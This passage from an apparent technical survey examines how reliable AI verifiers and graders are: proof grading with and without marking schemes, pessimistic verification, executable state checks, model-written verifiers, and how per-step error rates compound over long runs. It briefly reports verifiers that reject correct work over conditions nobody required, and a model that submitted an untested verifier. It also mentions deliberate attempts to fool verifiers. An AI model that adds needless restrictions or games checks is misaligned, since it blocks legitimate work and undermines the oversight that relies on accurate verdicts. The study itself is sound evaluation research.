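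Two features of the benchmark make these error rates higher than they would be on ordinary proofs. The team removed easy proofs by keeping those on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts. Also, under the scoring instructions, a proof counts as correct only if the experts found no errors, so some of the falsely approved proofs may contain only a minor slip. Minor slips are unlikely to explain most of the false approvals, since 99 of GPT-5.5's 112 involved faulty reasoning or an incomplete or badly structured argument.

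Models that write proofs well don't necessarily check them well. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote more correct proofs also rejected more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to reject more valid proofs too, and the correlation between proof-writing performance and overall verification score was only 0.21.

### Grading the same proofs with and without a marking scheme

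A marking scheme is the closest thing in mathematics to an acceptance criterion written for the task. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof on the IMO's 0–7 scale. Six models then graded the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither.

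One scheme is for a proof that a certain polynomial must have a root that isn't a real number. Part of the argument multiplies a smaller polynomial $Q$ by $(x+r_1)$ and by $(x+r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are different. Both products have a zero coefficient at $x^m$. If $b_m$ and $b_{m-1}$ are the coefficients of $Q$ at $x^m$ and $x^{m-1}$, this means that

$$r_1 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0, \qquad r_2 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0.$$

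Subtracting gives $(r_1 - r_2)\,b_m = 0$. Since $r_1 \neq r_2$, both $b_m$ and $b_{m-1}$ must be zero. The scheme awards two points for this deduction and suggests taking one off if the proof never uses $r_1 \neq r_2$. A verifier told only to check each step has to notice that omission without help. The scheme also caps the total at five points if the proof of the final lemma is flawed, and gives full marks for either of two standard proofs of that lemma.

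In the table, the first number is how far the model's average score was above or below the experts'. The number in brackets is Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well the model's ranking of the proofs matches theirs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 (0.44) | +0.5 (0.48) | −0.4 (0.48) | 0.0 (0.50) |
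| GPT-5 | +1.0 (0.40) | +0.8 (0.50) | −0.2 (0.54) | +0.3 (0.53) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 (0.32) | +1.3 (0.41) | +0.2 (0.49) | +0.6 (0.53) |
| o4-mini | +1.6 (0.43) | +1.0 (0.47) | +0.3 (0.51) | +0.8 (0.48) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 (0.10) | +2.5 (0.29) | +0.4 (0.45) | +0.7 (0.43) |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 (0.21) | +1.9 (0.34) | +1.0 (0.38) | +1.8 (0.48) |

Without any criterion, all six models graded the proofs too generously. The marking scheme removed most of that generosity and improved how every model ranked the proofs. Simply subtracting a point from every score would leave the ranking almost unchanged, so the scheme also made the models better at telling strong proofs from weak ones. A reference solution alone helped less. Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made every model more generous again, possibly because the model could use the solution to fill gaps in a proof.

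Part of the improvement may come from knowing how the points were divided rather than from finding errors. The experts scored the proofs with the same schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted from the reference solutions. A model without the scheme had to guess how many points each part was worth. Even experts disagree about how to award points. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), two annotators gave the same score to only 58% of the flawed solutions, though 85% of their scores were within a point of each other. None of the 20 models tested matched that level of agreement.

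The scores also don't show how many flawed proofs a grader would pass outright, although inflated scores fairly clearly make false approvals more likely. An average that is one point too high could come from slightly high scores on every proof or from full marks for a few bad ones.

### Valid proofs that take another route

A marking scheme based on one solution could lead a verifier to reject a proof that takes a different approach, just as Gaia2's single set of reference actions leads to alternative solutions being rejected. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model that graded students' proofs sometimes compared them with the instructor's solution and gave lower marks when the approach differed a lot. It also penalised students for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

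Several grading prompts are designed to avoid penalizing valid proofs that differ from the reference solution or marking scheme. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instructs its judge to match the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent points in the scheme, and not to deduct marks just because a listed step is missing. One of the prompts in *QED-Nano* (2026) presents the reference solution as an example of a sufficient proof, not the only acceptable one. *RefGrader* (2025) gives the grader several candidate solutions. This led to substantially better grading than a single pass without them, though the workflow also had more steps.

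Instructions like these make sense, but it's hard to say how many valid proofs they save from harsh grading. A trustworthy estimate would need a set of correct proofs that don't use the reference method, graded with and without the scheme. The average scores that Ma and colleagues report can't provide this estimate, because a few harsh verdicts on unusual proofs would hardly affect them.

### Rejecting a proof if any review finds an error

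Another way to catch more errors is to review the proof several times and reject it if any review finds one. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call this pessimistic verification. They tested three forms:

- The simple form repeats the same review of the whole proof.
- The vertical form splits the proof into short passages and has one review concentrate on each.
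- The progressive form begins with the whole proof, then checks halves, then quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

Majority voting helped as little here as it did on web tasks. Under the pessimistic rule, a single objection is enough to reject a proof, whether or not it is sound. If each review catches an error with probability 0.66 and wrongly objects to a valid proof with probability 0.08, three independent reviews would catch 96% of the flawed proofs but also reject about 22% of the valid ones.

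Real reviews aren't independent, so both effects are smaller. On 1,000 proofs of IMO-level problems, the progressive form with up to seven checks lowered GPT-5-mini's TPR from 92% to 85% and raised its TNR from about 66% to 82%. The 66% is calculated from the published TPR and balanced F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR. $d'$ rose only from 1.8 to 1.9, so the verifier mostly became stricter. Tightening its threshold alone until TPR fell to 85% would have raised TNR to about 78%.

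Huang and colleagues argue that the loss of valid proofs is smaller than it appears. They reread proofs that a verifier had rejected but the annotators had given full marks.

| Verifier | Cases | Critical error that the annotators had missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

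Most rejections by the stronger models pointed to a real fault. Whoever reread the proofs could see the verifier's objection, as the Universal Verifier's annotators could, and a persuasive objection can mislead. That risk is probably smaller here, because a reader can check independently whether a line of mathematics follows. If the reclassification is correct, the measured TPR is too low for the stronger models and about right for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

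Kong and colleagues also applied the pessimistic rule to their own verifier, which was trained on expert annotations and received reference solutions. Requiring eight approvals instead of one lowered its TPR from 81% to 79% and raised its TNR from 77% to 85%. That is a better trade-off than GPT-5-mini's, but the test set had only 94 proofs.

### Spelling out what each step must show

Proofs often don't state which earlier results a step uses. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as small modules, each listing its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. A verifier checks the modules separately, and another model call decides which objections matter. In effect, the rewritten proof gives each step its own criterion, that the argument must derive the stated conclusion from the listed premises.

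In one IMO solution, an early result stated that a set could not contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since a set can contain 1 and −2 and still satisfy the early result. The verifier detected the mismatch when the premise and the argument were together in one module.

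On the proofs from *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps over eight pessimistic runs, whether it judged the original proofs or the modules. With the modules it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof, so it was better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. Grading the rewritten proof in one call also beat judging the original, so the explicit premises seem to help even without separate checks. Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. A single run found about 16 of the errors with modules and 13 without, a difference that could be chance. About three-quarters of its objections were right either way.

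Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, adds a check on the verifier's own objections:

1. The verifier splits the proof into steps and marks each one as open.
2. It writes out each step in more detail, listing what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside sources, and what is routine.
3. A step passes only if the detailed version is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source.
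4. The verifier may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement, invalid inference or misused theorem.
5. It then re-examines the alleged flaw. If the objection turns out to concern only wording or an unstated convention, the step becomes open again.
6. The proof passes if every step passes. It fails if a flaw is confirmed or if the verifier makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

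The test used 21 proofs for questions that came up in mathematicians' own research. The verifier was scored correct on a flawed proof only if it rejected the proof and located a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Verifier | Flawed proofs missed, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
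| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, full procedure | 0 | 3 |

The full procedure missed no flawed proofs, but it made as many errors in total as the much simpler check of one sentence at a time. The two differ by only one proof in each column, too few to favour either. No version leaves out only the re-examination of objections, so the effect of that step is unknown. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, though it may have seen discussions of these proofs in training.

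The three valid proofs that the full procedure rejected all relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but experts assume they are positive for matrices of this type. Another proof assumed that a certain group was linear, as people in that field do. The verifier accepted this second proof once it had the problem's conditions and the reference solution, which supplied information the proof had left out.

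### When leniency helps

The models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri studied were much less lenient to begin with. The researchers tested them without extended reasoning on ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step solutions to problems from school to olympiad level. Ministral-3-14B rejected 69% of the correct solutions and approved only 3% of the wrong ones.

As the first section described, including a finished audit and repair of another solution in the prompt lowered the models' threshold for approval in all 15 combinations of model and wording. These are the rates for one wording, first without that audit and repair and then with them.

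| Model | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% |

False rejections fell by more than false approvals rose. Balanced accuracy went up in all 15 combinations, and the rise was still significant in six after statistical correction. Ministral became even more lenient when the earlier exchange contained a real error that it had found and repaired, so the models didn't seem to be merely repeating an earlier verdict of "correct".

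The extra leniency helped because many of the objections it removed were baseless. One author read 50 of Ministral's objections to correct solutions and judged 41 to be wrong. In one, the model confirmed that 5 trees producing 6 lemons each per year give 300 lemons in 10 years, then rejected the step over its handling of units. Another eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one may have revealed a mistake in the labels.

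With reasoning on, the two Qwen models rejected only about 6% of the correct solutions. The earlier exchange still lowered that rate by about one percentage point, but balanced accuracy no longer clearly improved. On a fifth model, Gemma-4-31B, the exchange instead increased false rejections by 1.6 percentage points. The researchers had excluded this model because it barely responded to explicit instructions to be strict or lenient.

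Whether a verifier should be stricter therefore depends partly on how often its objections are right. Of the 20 GPT-5 rejections that Huang and colleagues reread, 18 pointed to a real fault, so making GPT-5 more lenient would have let more faulty proofs through. Making Ministral more lenient mostly removed mistaken rejections. Developers can check how often their own verifier's objections are right by reading a few dozen of its rejections before they adjust its threshold.

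## Turning criteria into executable checks

Much of the evidence about an agent's work on a computer is in files, databases and settings that don't appear on the screen, so a verifier may be unable to tell whether the work meets even a clear criterion. One remedy is to turn the criterion into code that reads the application's state. In a comparison on 120 desktop runs, such code agreed with human verdicts on 113, while a model that read screenshots and used the same checklist agreed on 95. But models that write such code often add conditions nobody asked for, which makes the code reject correct work.

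### One checklist, two ways of checking it

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven checks per task. For each application, a model wrote small programs that read the application's state, for instance by querying its database or opening a saved file. A check runs one of these programs and compares the result with the value the task requires.

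To compare code with a model judge, the researchers had people judge 120 finished runs, then scored the same runs with each method. The model judge used the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps relevant to each checklist item, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. It agreed with people on 92.2% of the items, and the code agreed on 97.3%. The gap was wider for whole runs (79% for the model judge and 94% for the code), probably because one misjudged item can change the verdict on a run.

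In one near miss, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed "alpha beta" into one. If the cells are A1 and B1, the criterion is that A1 contains "alpha" and B1 contains "beta". In a screenshot, the words appear side by side, roughly where they belong, and only the position of a thin grid line shows the mistake. Code that reads the workbook rejects the run because it finds "alpha beta" in A1 and nothing in B1. A more precise criterion wouldn't have helped the model judge, because the screenshot didn't show clearly which cell held which word.

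The comparison favours code in one respect, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks whose outcome code can check. They set aside 17 others, such as diagram tasks in which an arrow has to connect two particular boxes, where a screenshot may be better evidence. They also don't divide the disagreements into false approvals and false rejections, so the judge may have been too strict on some of the 25 runs where it differed from people.

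The code wasn't reliable at first, either. An earlier version agreed with people on about 102 of the 120 runs (85.2%), only seven more than the model judge, and chance could explain so small a lead. To find faults in the code, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with a model's. They attributed 76 of the 159 disagreements to faulty checks, and an automatic procedure repaired 68.

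Faulty checks failed a correct run in darktable, a photo editor. The agent had imported, tagged and rated three images as required. The checks looked for the tags in the database file `library.db`, but darktable now keeps tag names in `data.db`. The query failed because the table didn't exist, and the checking program counted that error as a "no". As a result, the run failed four of its ten checks.

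### When the verifier may abstain

*OpenComputer* both gave the verifier access to the application's state and replaced a model's judgement with code. VeriCUA, the verifier by Sun and colleagues that inspects an application before writing a rubric, better isolates the effect of that access. On 74 Android runs, one version could only look at the interface, while the other could also read files and databases. The version with access approved 29 of the 33 successful runs, compared with 19 for the other, and both approved 3 of the 41 failed runs. Each additional correct verdict relied on something the verifier had read in a file or an application's database.

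So access to the state mainly helped VeriCUA to confirm good work. It didn't lower the false-approval rate here, probably because VeriCUA already withholds approval when it lacks evidence. On a live machine, it follows these rules:

- A requirement is met if at least one reading from a file, database or stored setting confirms it. The agent's own statement that it has finished can suggest where to look, but can't confirm anything.
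- A requirement is unmet only if two separate checks contradict it.
- If a mandatory requirement remains open and none is unmet, the verifier abstains. It also abstains when repeated passes over the same run reach different verdicts.

In one Android run, the agent had to record one video but recorded three. A model judge and a generated script both approved the run. VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store, where it could count the videos. It also had a stricter criterion, because its instructions for writing rubrics define "one video" as exactly one new video.

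The table adds generated scripts to the earlier comparison of VeriCUA with a plain model judge. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash. The model judge was given only the task and the final screenshot. For each task, a model wrote a script with full access to the device, but without first inspecting the application.

| Verifier | Android: TPR | False approvals | Desktop: TPR | False approvals | Scientific software: TPR | False approvals |
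|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 70% | 15% | 75% | 28% | 60% | 25% |
| Generated script | 85% | 17% | 78% | 26% | 73% | 22% |
| VeriCUA | 88% | 8% | 71% | 14% | 60% | 5% |

The published Android rates don't quite match the other published results, which imply 6, 8 and 3 false approvals among 41 failures, or 15%, 20% and 7%. The three verifiers rank in the same order in both sets of rates.

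The generated scripts could also read the machine's state, but on desktop and scientific tasks they approved almost as many failures as the model judge did. Access to the state isn't enough if a script checks the wrong place, as scripts written without inspecting the application sometimes did. VeriCUA was better than the scripts on both rates in the Android tests. On desktop tasks it was partly just stricter, with a $d'$ of 1.6 compared with 1.4 for the scripts, a difference that chance could explain. The desktop labels also contain errors. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false approvals were successes that the benchmark's script had wrongly marked as failures. The other two verifiers' false approvals may include similar cases.

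These rates count every abstention as a rejection. The published percentages are precise enough to work out roughly how many runs VeriCUA left undecided.

| | Successes: approved | Rejected | Undecided | Failures: approved | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 29 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 29 | 9 |
| Desktop | 114 | 4 | 42 | 28 | 136 | 37 |
| Scientific software | 24 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 85 | 37 |

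VeriCUA didn't approve 66 of the successful runs. It rejected only seven of these and left the other 59 undecided, so it seems strict almost entirely because it abstains. When it did reach a verdict, it leaned toward approval, rejecting 4% of the successes and approving 13% of the failures. The runs it decided are probably easier than the rest, so these rates shouldn't be compared with those of a verifier that decides every run.

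Whether to count an abstention as a rejection depends on how the verdict will be used. For training data, discarding an uncertain run does little harm. When a customer is waiting for a result, it would make more sense to have a person review the run. VeriCUA abstained on 142 of 604 runs, about one in four. If a person judged all of those correctly, the share of wrong verdicts would fall from 17% to about 7%. Nearly all of the remaining errors would be flawed runs that the verifier confidently approved.

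### When a written rule adds information

A verifier with full access to the database may still lack the information needed to determine what the database should contain. An example from *Veritas*, which writes a verifier for each task without a reference answer, involves Mia Kim, a silver member who wants a basic-economy flight with her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one free bag. The customer-service agent had that policy, but the model writing the verifier did not.

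Without a library of airline rules, Claude Code looked through existing reservations to work out the free bag allowance for basic economy. No basic-economy passenger had booked a bag, so it concluded that the allowance was zero, and its verifier rejected the correct booking, which had one bag. With the library, Claude Code found a rule from another task that gave silver members two free bags in ordinary economy. It correctly guessed that basic economy would allow one fewer.

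*Veritas* adds three things to a coding agent: the library, a list of the evidence that the verifier will have when it runs, and nine general principles, such as never accepting a candidate that only claims success and never rejecting a correct one for a harmless difference in form. The researchers removed each addition in turn and measured agreement with the official verdicts on 58 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, using Cohen's kappa and counting missing verdicts as errors.

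| Version | Agreement on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence list | 0.726 |
| Without the domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the general principles | 0.250 |
| Coding agent with none of them | 0.563 |

Removing the rules caused a drop of 0.315, far larger than the difference between repeated runs, which was 0.04 in one setup and 0.08 in another. But the version without rules also did worse than the plain agent, which had no rules either. The additions evidently affect one another, so the drop doesn't measure how much the rules would improve an ordinary verifier. When the researchers gave all three additions to Claude Code, they corrected its verdict on Kim's booking, but its overall agreement fell from 0.726 to 0.688, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

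Removing the rules made no difference on SWE-bench because *Veritas* never used the rule library there. It uses the library only when the verifier will receive a record of what the agent said and did, and on SWE-bench the verifier receives only the repaired code. The result therefore isn't evidence that rules are useless for code.

The source of the rules also limits what the τ²-bench result shows. The airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark, and the banking rules were the titles of its policy documents, so the library in effect restored part of a policy that the experiment had withheld. A company could give its verifier the policy directly, as PolicyGuard does. Either way, the verifier needs the facts that the task leaves out, such as Kim's baggage allowance. Claude Code couldn't have worked out how many bags to expect from a criterion such as "the booking meets the customer's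 request".

The evidence list addresses a different mistake. In a banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity before handling a card application. The researchers took a correct run and deleted the call that recorded the identity check. The customer still gave a date of birth in the conversation, and the plain agent's verifier accepted that as proof. The verifier that *Veritas* wrote required a database record and rejected the run. The list came with instructions to rely on the database whenever it could settle a requirement.

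### Conditions that nobody required

Machine-written checks can also be too strict, demanding something the user never asked for, as the Universal Verifier's early rubrics did. *VerifierBench* measured this by having 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks and running those verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions. The hidden solutions for each task included several correct ones that differed in harmless ways, along with ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

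Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at approving correct ones. Depending on the model, they approved 21% to 70% of correct solutions (the TPR) and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones (the TNR). GPT-6 Astra had the best balance in the main test, with a TPR of 67% and a TNR of 95%. Averaged over the models, the TPR was 79% when the verifier only had to check which tools the agent had called and with what arguments, 40% for software repairs, and 28% for tasks that depended on the resulting state of an environment.

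In one banking task, the agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools, meant to stop the agent from making unrelated changes. The task allowed a read-only tool for looking up a customer's past disputes, but the list left it out. All nine correct solutions used that tool, and the verifier rejected them all as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation". It rejected them before running any of them, so it never checked the application or the recorded reason. Gaia2's verifier avoids this error by ignoring actions that only read data.

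GPT-6 Astra had tried to test its verifier on a solution it considered correct. That solution didn't use the dispute lookup, so the test couldn't have revealed the problem. The test also failed because the model had used up its allowance of program runs. It acknowledged that it hadn't confirmed that any correct solution would pass, and submitted the verifier anyway.

A successful test can also mislead. In one software-repair task, the verifier rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes and all four correct solutions made one. The model had tested its verifier on a repair to a different file, so the test passed without exposing the needless restriction.

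### Useless verifiers hidden in an average

The average rates don't show how unevenly these mistakes occur. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote, 75 rejected every solution, correct or not. They accounted for 551 of the 587 false rejections, so the other 147 verifiers wrongly rejected only 36 of 1,015 correct solutions, or 3.5%. Those 147 approved about 8% of wrong solutions on average.

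About a third of the verifiers were useless and most of the rest were good, but their combined TPR of 64% and TNR of 95% look like the results of a single strict verifier. Changing a threshold or softening every criterion would be the wrong fix. Running each new verifier on one solution that a person has confirmed as correct would expose all of the useless ones. A new request may not have such a solution yet, but if a verifier will judge many runs of the same task, a person could check its first rejections.

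More reasoning didn't solve the problem. 70 of the 222 verifiers still rejected everything at a higher effort setting. The model also used up its allowance of program runs on 77 of the 127 tasks that let it run programs, up from 4 at the lower setting.

The official scripts in these benchmarks tend to make the opposite error. *Veritas* tested the scripts for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench with deliberately altered solutions. On 33 tasks, the script accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On another 24, all in the airline domain, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. PolicyGuard's airline test also had 24 requests that the policy forbids. If these are the same tasks, its perfect score on them shows that the agents made no forbidden change, but is little evidence that they dealt with the customer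 properly.

*VerifierBench* excluded 45 of its original 267 tasks because of faults in the official material. In 35 of them, the script counted skipped tests as passes. Executable checks therefore need testing too, on work that should pass and work that should fail.

### Choosing the best of several coding runs

Some systems use a verifier to choose among several attempts at the same task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* does this by scoring coding runs on three general criteria. The paper tests the method on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, and measures accuracy as how often a correct run scores higher than a failed run of the same task. It reports that averaging the scores for the three criteria was about two to three points more accurate than using any one criterion alone.

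The gain from combining three criteria may have little to do with their content. The study compared the combination with each criterion used alone, not with a single question about overall correctness. Averaging several scores also removes some random error, whatever the questions are. Going from one evaluation to an average of 16 repeated evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%, about as much as using three criteria did. A fairer test would compare the three criteria with three repetitions of one general question.

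This kind of accuracy doesn't measure how many failed runs the verifier would approve. A verifier that gave every correct run 18 points out of 20 and every failed run 17 would always rank the correct run higher, but with a pass mark of 15 it would approve every failure. Actual scores can be almost that close. When Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, applied the same scoring method to 180 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such small differences may be enough to rank two runs, but they give a developer no obvious pass mark.

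Their own system, also called Agent-as-a-Verifier, replaces the scores with checks that it runs:

1. A model writes the conditions for success from the task and information about the starting environment. It doesn't see the agent's run or its final answer.
2. Another model looks for faults in these conditions. It tries to describe a result that meets all of them but is still wrong, or a correct result that fails one of them.
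3. For each condition, one model proposes a way to check it, another carries out the check, and a third reviews whether the evidence is good enough. The system saves the evidence so that people can inspect it or repeat the check.
4. Ordinary code combines the results. A run ranks highest if every essential condition has passed, and lowest if conclusive evidence shows that one has failed. Runs that the system couldn't fully check rank in between.

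For the cable purchase in the first section, the second step might produce a case in which the agent bought a two-metre cable while a cheaper one was on the next page, which would expose a missing condition. It might also produce a case in which free delivery offsets a higher price, which would expose a condition that is too strict. The step can therefore reveal the causes of both false approvals and false rejections, but only if the model generates the right cases.

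The test used five recorded runs for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the system had to pick one run per task. The researchers recreated the state each run had left behind so that their system could inspect it. On 53 tasks, the choice made no difference because all five runs had passed or all five had failed. On the other 36, the system picked a successful run 30 times. The scoring method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* did so 24 times with the same model, and about 28 times in an earlier test with a different model.

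The six-task lead may be chance, and the scoring rule probably favours the new system. When several runs tied for first place, the researchers counted the choice as correct if any of them had passed. A system that sorts runs into a few categories will produce more ties than one that gives finely graded scores. For example, a system that ranked all five runs equal would get full credit on all 36 tasks.

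Even with a fair rule for ties, the number of good choices wouldn't be a false-approval rate. On three of the 89 tasks, all five runs had failed, so any system that must pick one will pick a failure. A system that can mark a run as unverified could decline to choose, but the test doesn't measure how often it would. To find out, the researchers would have to define which verdicts count as approval and have the system judge each of the 445 runs separately. They could then report the share of failed runs that the system approves and the share of successful runs that it doesn't.

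## What per-step error rates mean for a long run

Most of the false-approval rates cited so far are for a single verdict. An agent on a long task may receive dozens of verdicts, and one approved mistake can spoil the result. A rate that seems tolerable for one step can therefore be far too high for the whole run.

### Wrong steps that get through

Let $e$ be the chance that a step is wrong and $F$ the verifier's false-approval rate. A step is then both wrong and approved with probability $eF$. If steps are independent of each other, the chance that this never happens in $n$ steps is $(1-eF)^n$, so

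$$P(\text{at least one wrong step approved}) = 1-(1-eF)^n.$$

The table shows the result when 5% of the steps are wrong.

| Steps | No verifier | $F$ = 50% | $F$ = 20% | $F$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 63% | 22% |

To keep the risk at 5% over 100 steps, the verifier could approve only about 1% of the wrong steps. Halving the agent's error rate $e$ lowers the risk as much as halving the verifier's false-approval rate $F$, because the risk depends on the two rates only through their product $eF$. The formula assumes that the agent replaces every rejected step with a correct one.

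### Errors that come in clusters

In real runs, errors at different steps aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independence a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

One reason is that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Based on a manual reading of annotated failures, the paper estimates that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). It adds that whether a step was correct is partly a matter of judgement in these tasks. In two experiments on ALFWorld, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 3%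 and 6% of runs with an early first error succeeded.

Verifiers' errors can cluster too. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models judging the steps of tool-using agents often miss small errors in long texts. Gemini's accuracy dropped substantially on the longest runs without extended reasoning but stayed fairly stable with it. The false-approval rate may therefore rise during a run.

A run contains $neF$ approved wrong steps on average, whether or not the steps are independent. With 20 steps, $e$ = 5% and $F$ = 50%, that average is 0.5. If the approved wrong steps cluster, they affect fewer runs, but each affected run contains more of them. The share of affected runs can't exceed $neF$, so it is at most 50% here, compared with 40% if the steps are independent. This limit holds only if $e$ and $F$ are measured on steps in real runs, because rates measured on isolated steps leave out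 the mistakes that earlier mistakes cause.

The assumption that every rejection leads to a repair is harder to defend. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a deviation in 31%, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample would have excluded most runs with a successful repair, so repairs work more often than this result suggests. Still, in 56 of the 95 runs the fault was in a plan or policy, so an agent returned to an earlier state would have repeated it.

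### When every check has to pass

Adding checks has a cost on the other side. Suppose that work must pass $m$ criteria, and that the verifier wrongly fails each one with probability $r$ when the work is correct. If these errors are independent, the verifier rejects correct work with probability

$$1-(1-r)^m.$$

If each criterion wrongly fails correct work 2% of the time ($r$ = 2%), a verifier that checks 27 criteria, the number in one of Anthropic's sprint contracts, rejects 42% of correct work. Lowering that to 5% would require an $r$ of about 0.2%. The same arithmetic applies to steps, so a verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will interrupt a third of flawless 20-step runs.

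Small error rates on individual checks could explain why VeriMAP rejected 53% to 70% of the correct programs on the harder programming benchmark. If its roughly 16 checks per task all contributed to the verdict and erred independently, each check would have to wrongly fail only 5% to 7% of correct programs to produce that rejection rate.

A long list of criteria can also make a verifier look better at catching errors than it is. Suppose a piece of work has one fault, which violates one of the 27 criteria, and the verifier misses that violation 40% of the time. If it also wrongly fails each of the other 26 criteria 2% of the time, it approves the work only $0.4 \times 0.98^{26}$ = 24% of the time. The drop from 40% to 24% comes entirely from baseless objections to other parts of the work, and an agent that acted on those objections would leave the fault in place.

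Allowing one failed criterion would cut wrongful rejections from 42% to 10%, but it would also let through work that fails one essential requirement, such as a purchase of the wrong item. Checking each failed criterion a second time is safer, and would lower wrongful rejections to about 1% if the two checks were independent. The same model is likely to repeat its mistake, though, so the second check should use different evidence where possible.

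### Retrying until the verifier approves

Many systems send rejected work back and let the agent try again. Suppose that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Approved work is then as likely to be wrong on the fifth attempt as on the first, so the share of delivered work that is wrong doesn't change. More attempts only make it likelier that the agent delivers something. As in the first section, let $s$ be the agent's success rate and $R$ the false-rejection rate, so that the verifier approves a given attempt with probability $A = s(1-R)+(1-s)F$. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general formula that in this simple case gives the probability of delivering correct work within $N$ attempts as

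$$\frac{s(1-R)}{A}\,\bigl[1-(1-A)^N\bigr].$$

The fraction in front is the verifier's precision, and no number of attempts can raise the result above it. The table applies the formula to an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and a verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct work.

| False-approval rate | Attempts allowed | Correct work delivered | Wrong work delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
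| 50% | 1 | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 50% | 3 | 44% | 52% | 5% |
| 50% | 10 | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 20% | 3 | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| 20% | 10 | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 5% | 1 | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| 5% | 3 | 62% | 7% | 30% |
| 5% | 10 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Attempts four to ten add only two percentage points of correct work with the lenient verifier, because it has usually approved something wrong by then. They add 25 points with the strictest of the three verifiers.

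Retries can raise the share of delivered work that is wrong, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might succeed 60% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half, for an average of 30%. If the verifier approves all correct work and 20% of wrong work, 32% of the work approved on the first attempt is wrong. If the agent retries until the verifier approves, that share rises to 56%, because every task the agent can't do eventually gets a false approval. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) used a similar model with easy and hard tasks.

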